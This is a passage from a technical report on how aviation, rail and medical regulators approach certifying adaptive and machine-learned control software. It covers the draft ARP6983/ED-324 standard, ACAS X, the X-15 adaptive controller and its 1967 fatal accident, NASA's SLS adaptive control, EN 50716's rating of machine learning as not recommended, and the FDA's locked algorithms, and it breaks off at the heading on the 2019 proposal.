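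Developers who want one procedure for both America and Europe are waiting for ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that the American body SAE International is writing with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It would do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary code. The first issue is restricted to frozen models from supervised learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to an FAA meeting, also limits it to level C, so developers cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis gives a higher level.

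The presenters said they had excluded online learning to limit risk. They also described a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That description does not cover a controller that was correct when it was qualified but has changed since.

The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its original publication date of June 2026. In late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

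Regulators may still disagree after publication. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants makers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much a small change in the input changes the output, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

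### ACAS X: optimised on the ground, fixed in the air

Aviation regulators have already approved one system, ACAS X, whose decisions come from computer optimisation rather than rules engineers wrote one by one. It succeeds TCAS, the airliner system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers designed the TCAS logic around particular scenarios. The FAA describes the logic that replaces it as "weighted risk models developed through machine learning".

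"Machine learning" is a loose term for what happened. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move over the next few seconds. They gave each bad outcome a cost, very high for a collision and lower for a needless alert or a reversed instruction. They then divided the possible situations into a grid, using the aircraft's relative altitude, their climb rates, the time until they pass and the instruction already in force. For each situation *s* and possible instruction *a*, a computer calculated the expected total cost *Q*:

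*Q*(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost + average, over the possible next situations *s*′, of the lowest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The computer worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass each other, where the penalties are known. This method, dynamic programming, needs a model but no training examples. The engineers used data mainly to test and tune the system, in simulated encounters they built from radar recordings of real traffic.

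The result is a large table of penalties. In flight, the computer estimates the situation from its sensors, looks up the penalty for each instruction and chooses the instruction with the lowest one, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. It repeats this every second, but the table never changes. As in a Kalman filter, the updated estimates describe only the present situation, so ACAS X does not learn in service.

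The fixed table made approval manageable. The program that reads it is ordinary code, which developers can trace to requirements. The industry standard supplies the same tables to every manufacturer, so the results of millions of simulated encounters apply to the whole fleet. Outsiders can also check the entries. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved mathematically which instructions are safe in which situations, compared the results with the tables of the time and found some conflicts.

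Manufacturers usually develop collision-avoidance software to level B, which is above the ceiling for learned components in both EASA's guidance and the draft industry standard. ACAS X could exceed that ceiling because its makers could present its lookup table as data computed from an explicit model. A ban on learned components would cover ACAS X only if the drafters counted optimisation as learning.

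ACAS Xu, the version for drones, shows how small that difference can be. Its tables took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them in less than three megabytes. Katz and colleagues' proof is about these experimental networks. As with the fuel gauge, engineers can measure the networks' errors against the original tables.

### A ban or a missing method?

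In late 2026, the four classes of controller stood as follows:

| Class | Route to approval | Highest level with an agreed or proposed route |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | DO-178C | A |
| Frozen learned | Case by case, with a common standard in draft | C in the draft standard and EASA's guidance; D in the Collins case |
| Bounded adaptive | DO-178C for the code, but no agreed way to show that the adaptation is safe | None |
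| Open-ended learning | None; the FAA treats it as a research topic | None |

Neither the new standard nor DO-178C fully covers bounded adaptive controllers. The new standard applies to trained models, and a hand-written adjustment formula is not one. Tracing the formula's code under DO-178C does not show that the aircraft stays stable while the gains change. Adaptive controllers have flown on experimental aircraft, where the FAA accepts more risk than it does on airliners.

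EASA has come close to banning frozen networks at levels A and B. It said it would not accept them at first, citing a lack of methods, and promised to revisit the limit. The exclusion of learning in service is less formal. The FAA's roadmap does not prohibit it, and a company could still propose a learning controller and try to agree on an issue paper with the FAA. The company would have to invent the assurance method itself and persuade the FAA to accept it.

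Existing American regulations arguably already amount to a ban on controllers that rewrite their own weights. They require approval for changes to an aircraft's type design, the official definition of what the maker may build, and a controller that rewrites its weights arguably changes that design without approval. The maker could answer that the approved design is the learning program, and that the weights are operating data, like the running sum in a cruise control. The FAA has suggested that learning systems may need new regulations, which implies some doubt that the present ones are enough.

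If the obstacle is a missing method, a company could remove it with one successful project, whereas a ban would last until someone changed the law. But few people in the official programmes are working on such a method. The FAA gave this work low priority, and EUROCAE's list of planned documents includes reinforcement learning, human factors and information security but not learning in service.

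## What happened when adaptive controllers were flown?

Adaptive controllers have flown since the 1950s, although aviation authorities still have no agreed way to certify them. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), tests on F-94 and F-101 jets had convinced the US government by 1958 that the idea was practical. But those jets flew in too narrow a range of conditions to test it fully. The Air Force therefore ordered an adaptive controller for the X-15, a rocket plane that launched from a B-52 bomber at an altitude of about 14 km and could coast above 100 km before gliding home. Honeywell's controller, the MH-96, flew on one of the three X-15s from December 1961.

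### Gain at the edge of oscillation

The X-15's tail surfaces had almost no effect near the top of a high flight and a strong effect minutes later in dense air. Engineers could have used a table to change the gains, but that would have required measurements of airspeed and air pressure. The MH-96 adaptive controller worked without them. It raised its own gain until the control loop was about to oscillate, as Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*.

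Suppose the loop starts to oscillate when the gain *k*, multiplied by the effectiveness *M* of the tail surfaces, reaches a fixed value *C*. The highest usable gain, called the critical gain, is then

*k*critical = *C*/*M*

If thicker air makes the control surfaces ten times as effective, the critical gain falls to a tenth. A controller that stays at the critical gain keeps *k* × *M* constant, so the aircraft responds the same way at every height without anyone needing to know *M*.

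To stay there, the MH-96 filtered out motion at the frequency where the loop tended to oscillate, measured its amplitude *A* and compared that with a set level *A*₀. In simplified form, the gain changed at the rate

*k*′ = γ(*A*₀ − *A*)

between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. The MH-96 was therefore a bounded adaptive controller.

Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements also produced some signal at that frequency, which increased *A* and so lowered the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics, which hid the oscillation and let the gain climb past the critical value.

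### What the MH-96 achieved

The MH-96 adaptive controller made 65 flights on one X-15 and reached 108 km. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s, but better in thin air. During re-entry, its high gain damped the aircraft's swings early. With fixed gains, the swings usually lasted until deceleration built up, and a pilot who then tried to damp them by hand could easily make them worse. An X-15 pilot called the adaptive version "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

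The MH-96 also compensated for changes to the aircraft. Technicians once coated one side of the horizontal tail with about a centimetre of heat-shield material, and the handling did not change. In a simulator, the controller gave acceptable handling even when engineers altered the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could fly it unaided.

NASA counted only two lasting failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed just one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more failed components that had made no difference in flight. The controller had two parallel channels, and if one failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. This made the controller reliable but hid faults from the pilot.

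On two flights the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the flight whose recording NASA published, the pitch gain had risen far above its critical value, so a modest pitch command drove the tail surfaces at their maximum speed. The same surfaces also controlled roll, and they could not move any faster to do so.

### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft on its 65th flight. The B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 27 km, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc. These times come from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. According to NASA, the motor was off-the-shelf and had a high-voltage component that the aircraft's designers did not know about. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but nobody had tested it for thin air.

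Electrical noise from the motor lowered the MH-96's gains. In dense air this would have mattered little, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to determine when to fire the small rockets that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. It switched them on when the average gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%. The noise therefore kept the rockets off for most of the time that the tail surfaces were useless, and no cockpit light warned the pilot, Adams.

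Adams had also switched the main attitude display to a special mode for one of the experiments. At 10:33:05 he began using a separate stick that fired the steering rockets directly. He apparently read the display as if it were in its normal mode, and turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. Twenty seconds later, ground control told him he was in "real good shape". The aircraft was soon flying sideways at an altitude of about 73 km, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin.

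The X-15 came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down in a steep dive. During the spin, Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation had masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so it had risen to its maximum. It stayed there as the aircraft fell into thicker air and the critical gain dropped. The tail surfaces began swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, with each cycle taking about a second and a half. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up at an altitude of about 18 km, and Adams died.

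### What caused the accident?

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing motor set off the accident, and they trace it to managers who had not required tests of experimental equipment. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control, because neither alerted Adams to control problems or false readings. Ground control had seen erratic data, and Adams had reported two warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Barshi and colleagues think he would very likely have survived if ground control had abandoned the mission then.

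Adams did not correct the heading error and forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, but he had an extremely heavy workload. The original investigators speculated that he was disoriented. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

They nevertheless conclude that the oscillation broke the aircraft and would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Thompson and Welsh likewise do not blame the adaptive design alone, because faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would also have prevented the oscillation. But they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite such practical compromises.

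A ban on changing gains would have prevented two of these events. Noise could not have switched off the steering rockets by lowering the gain, and the gain could not have risen during the spin. The steering rockets would have resisted Adams's heading error if the MH-96 had kept them on. But the faulty motor, the confusing display and the silence from the ground would have remained, so nobody can say whether he would have lived.

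The accident statistics do not settle whether adaptive controllers are safe. The three X-15s made 199 flights, about a third of them in the adaptive aircraft, so a single fatal accident striking at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of hitting that aircraft. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the adaptive X-15's crash the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is weak evidence of safety without a count of how many hours crews have flown with such controllers.

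Thompson and Welsh wanted an adaptive controller to show distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one before anyone chose it. Fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond six times the speed of sound, and designers could switch between several fixed gains if one was not enough.

### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the aircraft?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and the MH-96 on a computer. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, went into a spinning dive and showed the gain oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce Adams's excessive wing-rocking or his recovery from the spin.

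Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a controller for which they had a stability proof of the kind described earlier. It combined a gain table with an adaptive correction based on the difference between the aircraft's motion and a reference model's. Part of this difference arises only because the tail surfaces have reached their limits, which is called saturation. The new controller calculated that part and adapted only to the rest. In the MH-96, saturation had changed the gain in the wrong direction. With the new controller and the same simulated fault, the aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

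That conclusion is too strong. The simulation shows that one fault can make the old design fail and that the new design can handle it, but not that this fault occurred in 1967. NASA's accounts describe falling gains and disabled steering rockets, not a weakened tail surface. Dydek and colleagues also modelled the surfaces as able to move up to 30 degrees either way. Thompson and Welsh report that on the real flight the surfaces swung through only 20 degrees in total but reached their maximum speed, which a proof that accounts only for limited movement does not necessarily cover.

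The simulation also replaced Adams with a standard control formula that steered towards the planned path, so it could not test what happens when a pilot misreads a display. The new controller had a gain table and used more measurements, so the simulation does not show that better adaptation alone explains its success.

### Neural networks in flight

NASA later put an adaptive neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. Ladkin describes flights in the early 2000s that aimed to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces, for example to battle damage, and to improve some manoeuvres beyond what standard controls allowed. The network worked alongside an inversion controller, which uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the surface movements that will produce the motion the pilot wants. In such a design, the network corrects for errors in the model, which become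 large if a surface jams or breaks off.

The flights show that NASA was willing to fly an adaptive network with a pilot on board, over thinly populated desert. Ladkin's brief account does not compare the network with a fixed controller facing the same damage, so it is poor evidence that the network made the aircraft safer.

Ladkin also writes that a neural network landed an MD-11 airliner in 1995 using engine thrust alone, and that it kept learning in flight. NASA began the project after a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls in 1989. The MD-11 landings should not count as evidence for learning in service unless NASA's design documents confirm that the network learned in flight. Engine-only flight does not require learning, because a fixed formula can calculate the thrust changes needed for a requested climb or turn.

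### The Space Launch System

The Space Launch System is the rocket that carries NASA's Orion capsule towards the Moon. Its main controller takes its gains from a table. An adaptive part multiplies the resulting command by a number *k*, which is normally close to one. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give an approximate form of the rule, which can be written as

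*k*′ = *c*(1 − *k* + *E* − *S*)

Here *c* sets how fast *k* adjusts. *E* grows when the rocket responds differently from a reference model, and *S* grows when the engine-steering commands oscillate rapidly, which a bending structure or sloshing fuel could cause. If *E* and *S* stay constant, *k* settles at 1 + *E* − *S*. For example, if *E* is 0.3 and *S* is zero, *k* settles at 1.3, and it returns to one when the error disappears. This return is a form of leakage, but towards the table value instead of zero. A filter removes constant errors from *E*, so they cannot hold the gain at its upper limit.

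The designers took the idea for *S* from the X-15 and a related programme, but they did not copy the MH-96's search for the edge of oscillation:

| | MH-96 | Space Launch System |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gain | As high as possible without sustained oscillation | The value in the gain table |
| Raises the gain when | It detects too little oscillation | The rocket departs from the reference model |
| Lowers the gain when | It detects too much oscillation | It detects rapid oscillation |
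| Limits | One minimum and maximum for the whole flight | Multiples of the table value |

In an early version, *k* could range from 0.5 to 2. Those limits match a common guideline that a rocket should remain stable if its gain is halved or doubled. The version that flew also had fixed limits.

The designers wanted protection against errors in their model of the rocket. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket had flown with the wrong value for one of its bending frequencies. Its controller reinforced the bending, and the constant steering used up the hydraulic fluid. VanZwieten and colleagues list this as one of three launch failures that a similar adaptive part might have prevented.

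NASA tested the rocket's controller on an F/A-18 fighter in 2013. Software made the aircraft respond in pitch as slowly as the rocket, and the aircraft flew 95 simulated launches, some with severe faults. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, describes another test, in which engineers deliberately made a vibration of the airframe unstable and the controller suppressed it. NASA also flew the rocket's manual steering mode with the adaptive part on to look for harmful interactions between the two.

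A team then spent two years analysing its stability. They checked whether the rocket was stable with the gain at each limit, and whether a gain that kept moving between the limits could make it unstable. In simulations, adaptation added an average of 5 decibels to the gain margin, a factor of about 1.8. The team had a stability proof for a modified version of the rule without *S*, but they knew of no way to prove stability with *S* included, so they relied on an approximate method for predicting oscillations.

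The controller first flew on Artemis I, without a crew, on 16 November 2022. The multiplier mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. It moved further from one in yaw as the boosters burned out, which engineers had expected. It was also more active in roll than in the simulations, probably because of friction in the engine bearings. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm when little goes wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether that part can save a failing rocket. The evidence for that still comes from simulations and the F/A-18.

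NASA launched Artemis II with four astronauts on 1 April 2026 and judged in its early assessment that the rocket had delivered Orion accurately. That accuracy does not show how much the controller's gain changed during the flight. Starlust's *Artemis II was just the beginning* put the next flight in 2027, so the record until then is two launches. By themselves, two launches without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 78% per launch, with 95% confidence.

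### Do fixed limits explain why NASA accepted it?

The MH-96 also had limits on its gain, so limits alone cannot be the explanation. The gain was at its permitted maximum when the fatal oscillation began. That maximum suited near-vacuum but was dangerous in dense air, and the same pair of limits had to cover the whole flight. The Space Launch System's limits change with the gain table, so they can stay within the range where the rocket should be stable.

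The limits on the gain also depend on the model of the rocket, even though the adaptive part is there to correct errors in that model. If engineers have misjudged how the structure bends, even a permitted gain could make the rocket unstable. The term *S* should lower the gain in that case, but it is also the part without a proof. The ordinary controller has no guarantee when its model is wrong either, so both call for caution.

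NASA had other reasons to accept the design. The ordinary controller could fly the expected mission without the adaptive part. The adaptive part was simple enough to analyse with familiar methods, and engineers could remove it if it caused problems. Even so, about ten years passed between the first published design and the first launch. NASA was approving a controller for its own rocket, so its decision does not show whether a civil aviation authority would accept the same evidence.

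## How does rail treat learning components?

European rail comes closer than aviation to a written rule against learned components. *Railway Applications* (2023), usually called EN 50716, is CENELEC's standard for software in signalling and on board trains. CENELEC is the committee that writes Europe's electrotechnical standards. A table in EN 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as not recommended for any function with a safety integrity level.

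### One row of a table

EN 50716 sorts software into five grades: Basic Integrity for the least critical, then SIL 1 to SIL 4. For each grade it rates techniques as mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), neither recommended nor discouraged (–) or "positively Not Recommended" (NR). Table A.3, on software architecture, has 19 rows, including these:

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
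|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined interfaces | HR | HR | M |
| Defensive programming (code that checks its own values) | – | HR | HR |
| Safety bag (a separate monitor) | – | R | R |
| Error-correcting codes | – | – | – |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR |

CENELEC uses "dynamic reconfiguration" for software that moves its functions to the remaining hardware after a fault, not for learning in service. The table has no row for learning in service. The machine-learning row, which in effect discourages learned components, covers software that gets its behaviour from training data, even a network that the maker froze before delivery.

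EN 50716's provision on artificial intelligence may not cover bounded adaptive controllers. Suppose a train's computer updated its estimate of the brakes' strength after every stop, using a formula written by an engineer. The standard does not define artificial intelligence precisely enough to determine whether this qualifies. The developer would still have to reconcile the changing estimate with configuration management, the control of software versions, which is mandatory at every grade.

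### What "not recommended" allows

EN 50716 allows a developer to use an NR technique, but "the rationale behind using it shall be detailed" in the project's quality plan or in a document that the plan cites. The row is therefore a comply-or-explain rule, and a company with a good enough explanation could put a neural network in a SIL 4 function.

The rule is nevertheless a strong presumption against doing so, because developers have more to prove if they depart from the standard's approved combinations of techniques. One combination for SIL 3 and 4 includes defensive programming, fully defined interfaces and diverse programming, in which developers write several versions of a program and the computer compares their results. If developers choose an approved combination, the assessor must accept it and check only that they applied it correctly, but if they justify a different set, the assessor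 "may find this acceptable". A developer who uses a neural network must therefore persuade an assessor, with no agreed account of what evidence would be enough.

Even if the row were deleted, neural networks would have the same trouble in rail as in aviation with two other requirements. At SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC makes traceability mandatory and expects a measure of how many of the program's branches or paths the tests exercise.

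The presumption predates the current standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. According to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), EN 50128 mentioned artificial intelligence only briefly, as a possible way to forecast and correct faults and to choose maintenance work. This mention applied only at SIL 0, the old name for Basic Integrity. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) confirms that EN 50128 did not recommend AI at higher levels.

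The 2023 revision changed the scope more than the strictness. Under EN 50128, a developer could have argued that the old entry did not cover a camera network for reading signals because the network was not a fault-correction technique. EN 50716 explicitly mentions machine learning, so that argument no longer works.

### Four unsolved problems

An annex to EN 50716 gives four problems with learning components as reasons for caution. CENELEC calls these problems hard because nobody can yet be confident that existing techniques, or those under development, will solve them.

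- *Complete training data.* Developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write out the requirements in full. The data must then include so many cases that the train is unlikely to meet one they left out.
- *Verification.* Engineers cannot tell how much of a trained network their tests have covered, or make up for this by analysing its structure as they would analyse ordinary code.
- *Validation.* A network is useful because it handles cases that nobody specified. For those cases, engineers have no specification against which to check that it learned the right function.
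- *Adversarial changes and missing causes.* A small alteration to a picture can completely change the network's answer, partly because the network has learned correlations and not causes.

All four of CENELEC's objections apply even to a frozen network, which does not learn after approval.

The second problem is somewhat overstated, since Katz and colleagues did prove properties of small collision-avoidance networks. Engineers also have a partial answer to the fourth. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, who work for the train maker Alstom, describe networks that limit how fast their output can change. Suppose that none of a network's scores can change by more than *K* times the change in the image, and that the score for "stop signal" leads the next-highest score by *m*. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2*K* for each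 unit of change in the image, so the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

*m*/(2*K*)

If *K* is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the image must change by at least 0.3 units before the answer can change. When the lead is too small, the train can treat the reading as unreliable and use a slower method or ask a person. But the guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, and a network that confidently mistakes a stop signal for a proceed signal also has a large lead. Nor does the guarantee address how the network will read a type of signal that was missing from the training data.

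Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are also cautious about software that explains a neural network's decisions, because its explanations only approximate what the network did. They trust an explanation only if the model is simple enough to read directly, like the rule-based programs that engineers use for interlocking, which prevents signals from setting conflicting routes.

### The 2026 amendment

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on AI. Its foreword states that it "does not introduce new technical requirements" (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2026). Standards for AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage, according to the Estonian standards body's page on the draft (EVS, *Railway Applications*, 2026), so the committee made only "broadly editorial" changes. The draft keeps the NR ratings and does not resolve the four problems.

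iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page that reproduces much of the draft, includes the main clarification, a new sentence stating that the table is "not directly applicable" to support tools or to the work of producing source code and application data. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft code for a SIL 4 interlocking, but a small neural network running inside the interlocking would remain NR. The distinction makes sense given the four problems, because reviewers can read, trace and test the finished code regardless of who or what wrote it, but they cannot do the same with trained weights.

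A maker might try to use the exemption by calling a network's weights "application data", much as the developers of the helicopter weight estimator treated theirs as parameter data. That would probably fail, because the draft applies the table to functions that run in service, which would include the network. A fixed lookup table that a computer optimised in advance, as in ACAS X, would be more likely to qualify. At SIL 3 and 4, EN 50716 highly recommends formal proof that such data are correct.

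The draft also warns about cloud-based tools whose models keep changing. It advises developers to record the model version and consider keeping local copies so they can reproduce a result later. Comments closed on 26 June 2026, and the catalogue page lists publication as expected in April 2027. Until then, the 2023 text applies.

### Why metros do not need to learn

*Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, traces fully automatic, driverless metros to the 1980s, when the Port Island Line opened in Kobe, Japan, and the VAL opened in Lille, France. These trains exchange data with equipment along the track, so they do not have to interpret what is ahead of them.

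A designed controller can do the rest. If the track equipment reports that the train must stop within a distance *d*, and the brakes can slow it at a rate *b*, the highest safe speed is roughly

*v* = √(2*bd*)

A train that must stop within 200 metres, and whose brakes slow it by one metre per second every second, can travel at no more than 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. A real controller adds margins for delay, gradient and slippery rails, all of which engineers can write down and check. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the Copenhagen Metro's interlocking and speed control are at SIL 4 and its door control is at SIL 3. Metro operators also keep people off the line with tunnels, fences and often platform doors.

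Developers want driverless main-line trains to run on existing, unmodified track. Such a train has to read signals designed for human eyes and notice a person or a fallen tree. Its input is an image made of millions of brightness values, and developers use machine learning because nobody has found a reliable way to write down which combinations of values make a red signal.

A railway can avoid part of this problem by sending signal information to the train by radio, as the European Train Control System does. It would then have to equip its tracks, and the train would still need a way to detect obstacles. A ban on learned components would therefore not affect driverless metros, but it would make driverless main-line trains depend on investment in the track.

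### Freezing so that events can be replayed

Learning in service is not among the four problems in EN 50716, but the French railway safety authority, EPSF, addressed it in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). An internal working group wrote this note as a basis for debate and acknowledges that it has no expertise in machine learning. At the time, French national rules contained no requirements on machine learning.

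EPSF's position on learned components follows from how incidents are investigated. French operators report more than 20,000 safety events a year, and investigators analyse them to find out which safeguards failed. They must therefore be able to replay an event that involves a learned component. EPSF writes that, "at this stage", this requires learning to stop when the system enters service and a robust recorder to store the inputs for long enough.

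Later in the same note, EPSF asks whether freezing is "necessary and sufficient" for replay. Boucault and colleagues, who work for the authority, repeated the question in 2024 without answering it, so the freezing requirement is provisional.

Investigators can replay a frozen network only if its inputs were recorded. Freezing isn't strictly necessary for replay, since a recorder could easily store a single changing gain along with the inputs. A regulator that cares only about replay could therefore require that investigators be able to reconstruct the controller's state, and let the maker choose whether to freeze the controller or record its changes. The remaining reason to require freezing would be that a controller that changes is no longer the one the assessor approved.

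A frozen network can still become less accurate when its inputs change, a problem called drift. EPSF gives the examples of an ageing sensor, a differently tinted windscreen in front of the camera and a new type of signal gantry. It wants operators to monitor the network's accuracy, and asks whether the approval should be reviewed periodically. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider drift fairly easy to detect. Correcting it is expensive, because the maker may have to retrain the network, revise the conditions in which it may operate and validate it again.

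### How safe is safe enough?

EU Regulation 402/2013, as summarised by EPSF, sets design targets for electronic systems on railways. If a failure could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, the maker need not reduce the risk further once the chance of failure is at most one in a billion per hour. For a critical accident, the next class down, the figure is one in ten million per hour.

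Suppose a train passes 30 signals an hour, has no other protection, and would cause a catastrophe if it misread "stop" as "proceed". To meet the stricter target, it could make that mistake at most once in 30 billion readings. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. At 99%, the train would misread a signal about every three hours and 20 minutes.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because accuracy counts harmless mistakes as well as dangerous ones. EPSF illustrates this with a camera that sorts what lies ahead into "no obstacle", "human", "animal", "tree", "rock" or "smoke". The train brakes for all four solid obstacles, so mistaking a tree for a rock does not matter. For smoke it speeds up to the permitted maximum, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stopped train. The safety case therefore depends on how reliably the camera recognises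 smoke and a clear track. Even so, the targets are far beyond what testing alone can show.

The regulation also allows an applicant to use a less strict target after showing that this target maintains the existing level of safety in the country concerned. EPSF calls this principle non-regression, or *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"), and treats it as the minimum. Human drivers sometimes misread signals too, so a comparison with them could produce a much less strict target than one failure in a billion hours. The applicant would need good data on drivers' mistakes in the same conditions. In an explicit risk calculation, EPSF assesses non-regression separately for each hazard, so better signal reading could not simply make up for worse obstacle detection.

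Non-regression is a performance rule, and a learning controller could in principle satisfy it. The controller's maker would have to show that no later version would be less safe than the system it replaced. Showing that safety improves on average would not be enough.

Under the regulation, applicants can show that a risk is acceptable by following established practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has already proved safe, or calculating the risk explicitly. A learned signal reader has no established practice to follow and, so far, no comparable system in service. That leaves explicit calculation, which Boucault and colleagues expect to be partly statistical because they find a formal proof of a network's accuracy "difficult to envisage".

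Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, point out an awkward consequence of the statistical approach. If a frozen network misreads an image during validation, it will misread the same image in service. The regulator must then approve a system with a known error, exclude similar situations, or demand a validation without errors. Braband and Schäbe think regulators will probably have to tolerate some errors as part of the permitted failure rate. In ordinary software, a developer can usually fix such an error by correcting the line of code responsible.

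### How driverless-train projects argue for safety

Current projects try to limit how much depends on the learned component. KI-LOK, a German research project, studied shunting, in which trains move around a yard. According to *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), the researchers built a mathematical model of the yard and tested the steering logic with model checking, an automated search through the model's possible states. They found that the logic, which was designed rather than learned, was safe provided the AI-based perception system gave correct results. The proof rules out one source of accidents, but it assumes correct perception, which is the hardest part of the safety case.

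*D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, examines functions for automatic train operation whose failure could kill many people. It sets each function's safety integrity level (SIL) only after taking the railway's other safeguards into account. One of these is automatic train protection, an independent system that prevents the train from going too fast whatever the driving software commands.

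This method could allow a learned component on a train without any change to EN 50716, because the NR rating begins at SIL 1. A function that may fail more often than once in 100,000 hours, the limit for SIL 1, needs only Basic Integrity. If the target for the whole system is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and an independent safeguard catches all but one in 10,000 of the learned component's dangerous errors, the component may fail about once in 100,000 hours, which is at the boundary of Basic Integrity.

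By the 3/*n* rule, engineers could demonstrate that rate with 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred trains running ten hours a day would accumulate in 300 days. Braband and Schäbe suggest running a frozen network in the background while it makes no decisions, so the railway could gather those hours on ordinary trains with human drivers.

The argument works only where an independent safeguard exists. Train protection can stop a speeding train, but it cannot detect a person on the track. If only the camera can detect that person, the camera's function keeps the full safety requirement, and the NR rating applies.

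A human supervisor is a limited safeguard. Braband and Schäbe write that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it, but EPSF objects that people can judge only what the system shows them. If software that inspects rails misses a crack, the maintenance engineer gets no alert to check.

These arguments have not yet led to an approved system. In 2022 Braband and Schäbe knew of no approval, in any industry, for AI that takes a safety decision alone. They left out systems that keep learning in service because the problem is "far more complicated" for such systems. In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reported that railways still used AI only where safety did not depend on it. They want safety specifications written for AI, whereas Braband and Schäbe thought it might be quicker to work within the existing standards, by testing at low SILs and using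 a mathematical model of the data at higher ones. EN 50716 leaves Braband and Schäbe's approach open, because a developer could offer such a model as the written rationale.

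## How do medical-device rules handle software that changes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. It has gone further than the aviation and rail authorities in letting makers change learned software after approval. By June 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. Most read scans or warn staff rather than control a machine, but the FDA has also cleared insulin pumps that adjust their own dosing.

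### Locked algorithms

A device maker can enter the US market by three main routes. Under the most common, 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which is based on evidence about the device itself. The third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA reviews a particular version of the product on each route, and an algorithm that kept learning could diverge from that version, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out.

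The FDA at first typically authorised only "locked" algorithms. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, it defined these as algorithms that give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. Its examples include lookup tables and complex classifiers, so the term covers both designed systems and learned systems that have been frozen. The FDA's practice was close to a rule against learning during use, whereas the European rail standard discourages learned components.

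Under the existing rules, a maker had to apply again if a software change could significantly affect performance or introduce a serious new risk. This is workable if the maker retrains the product once a year, but a program that retrained itself nightly might need a new application each day.

### The 2019 proposal

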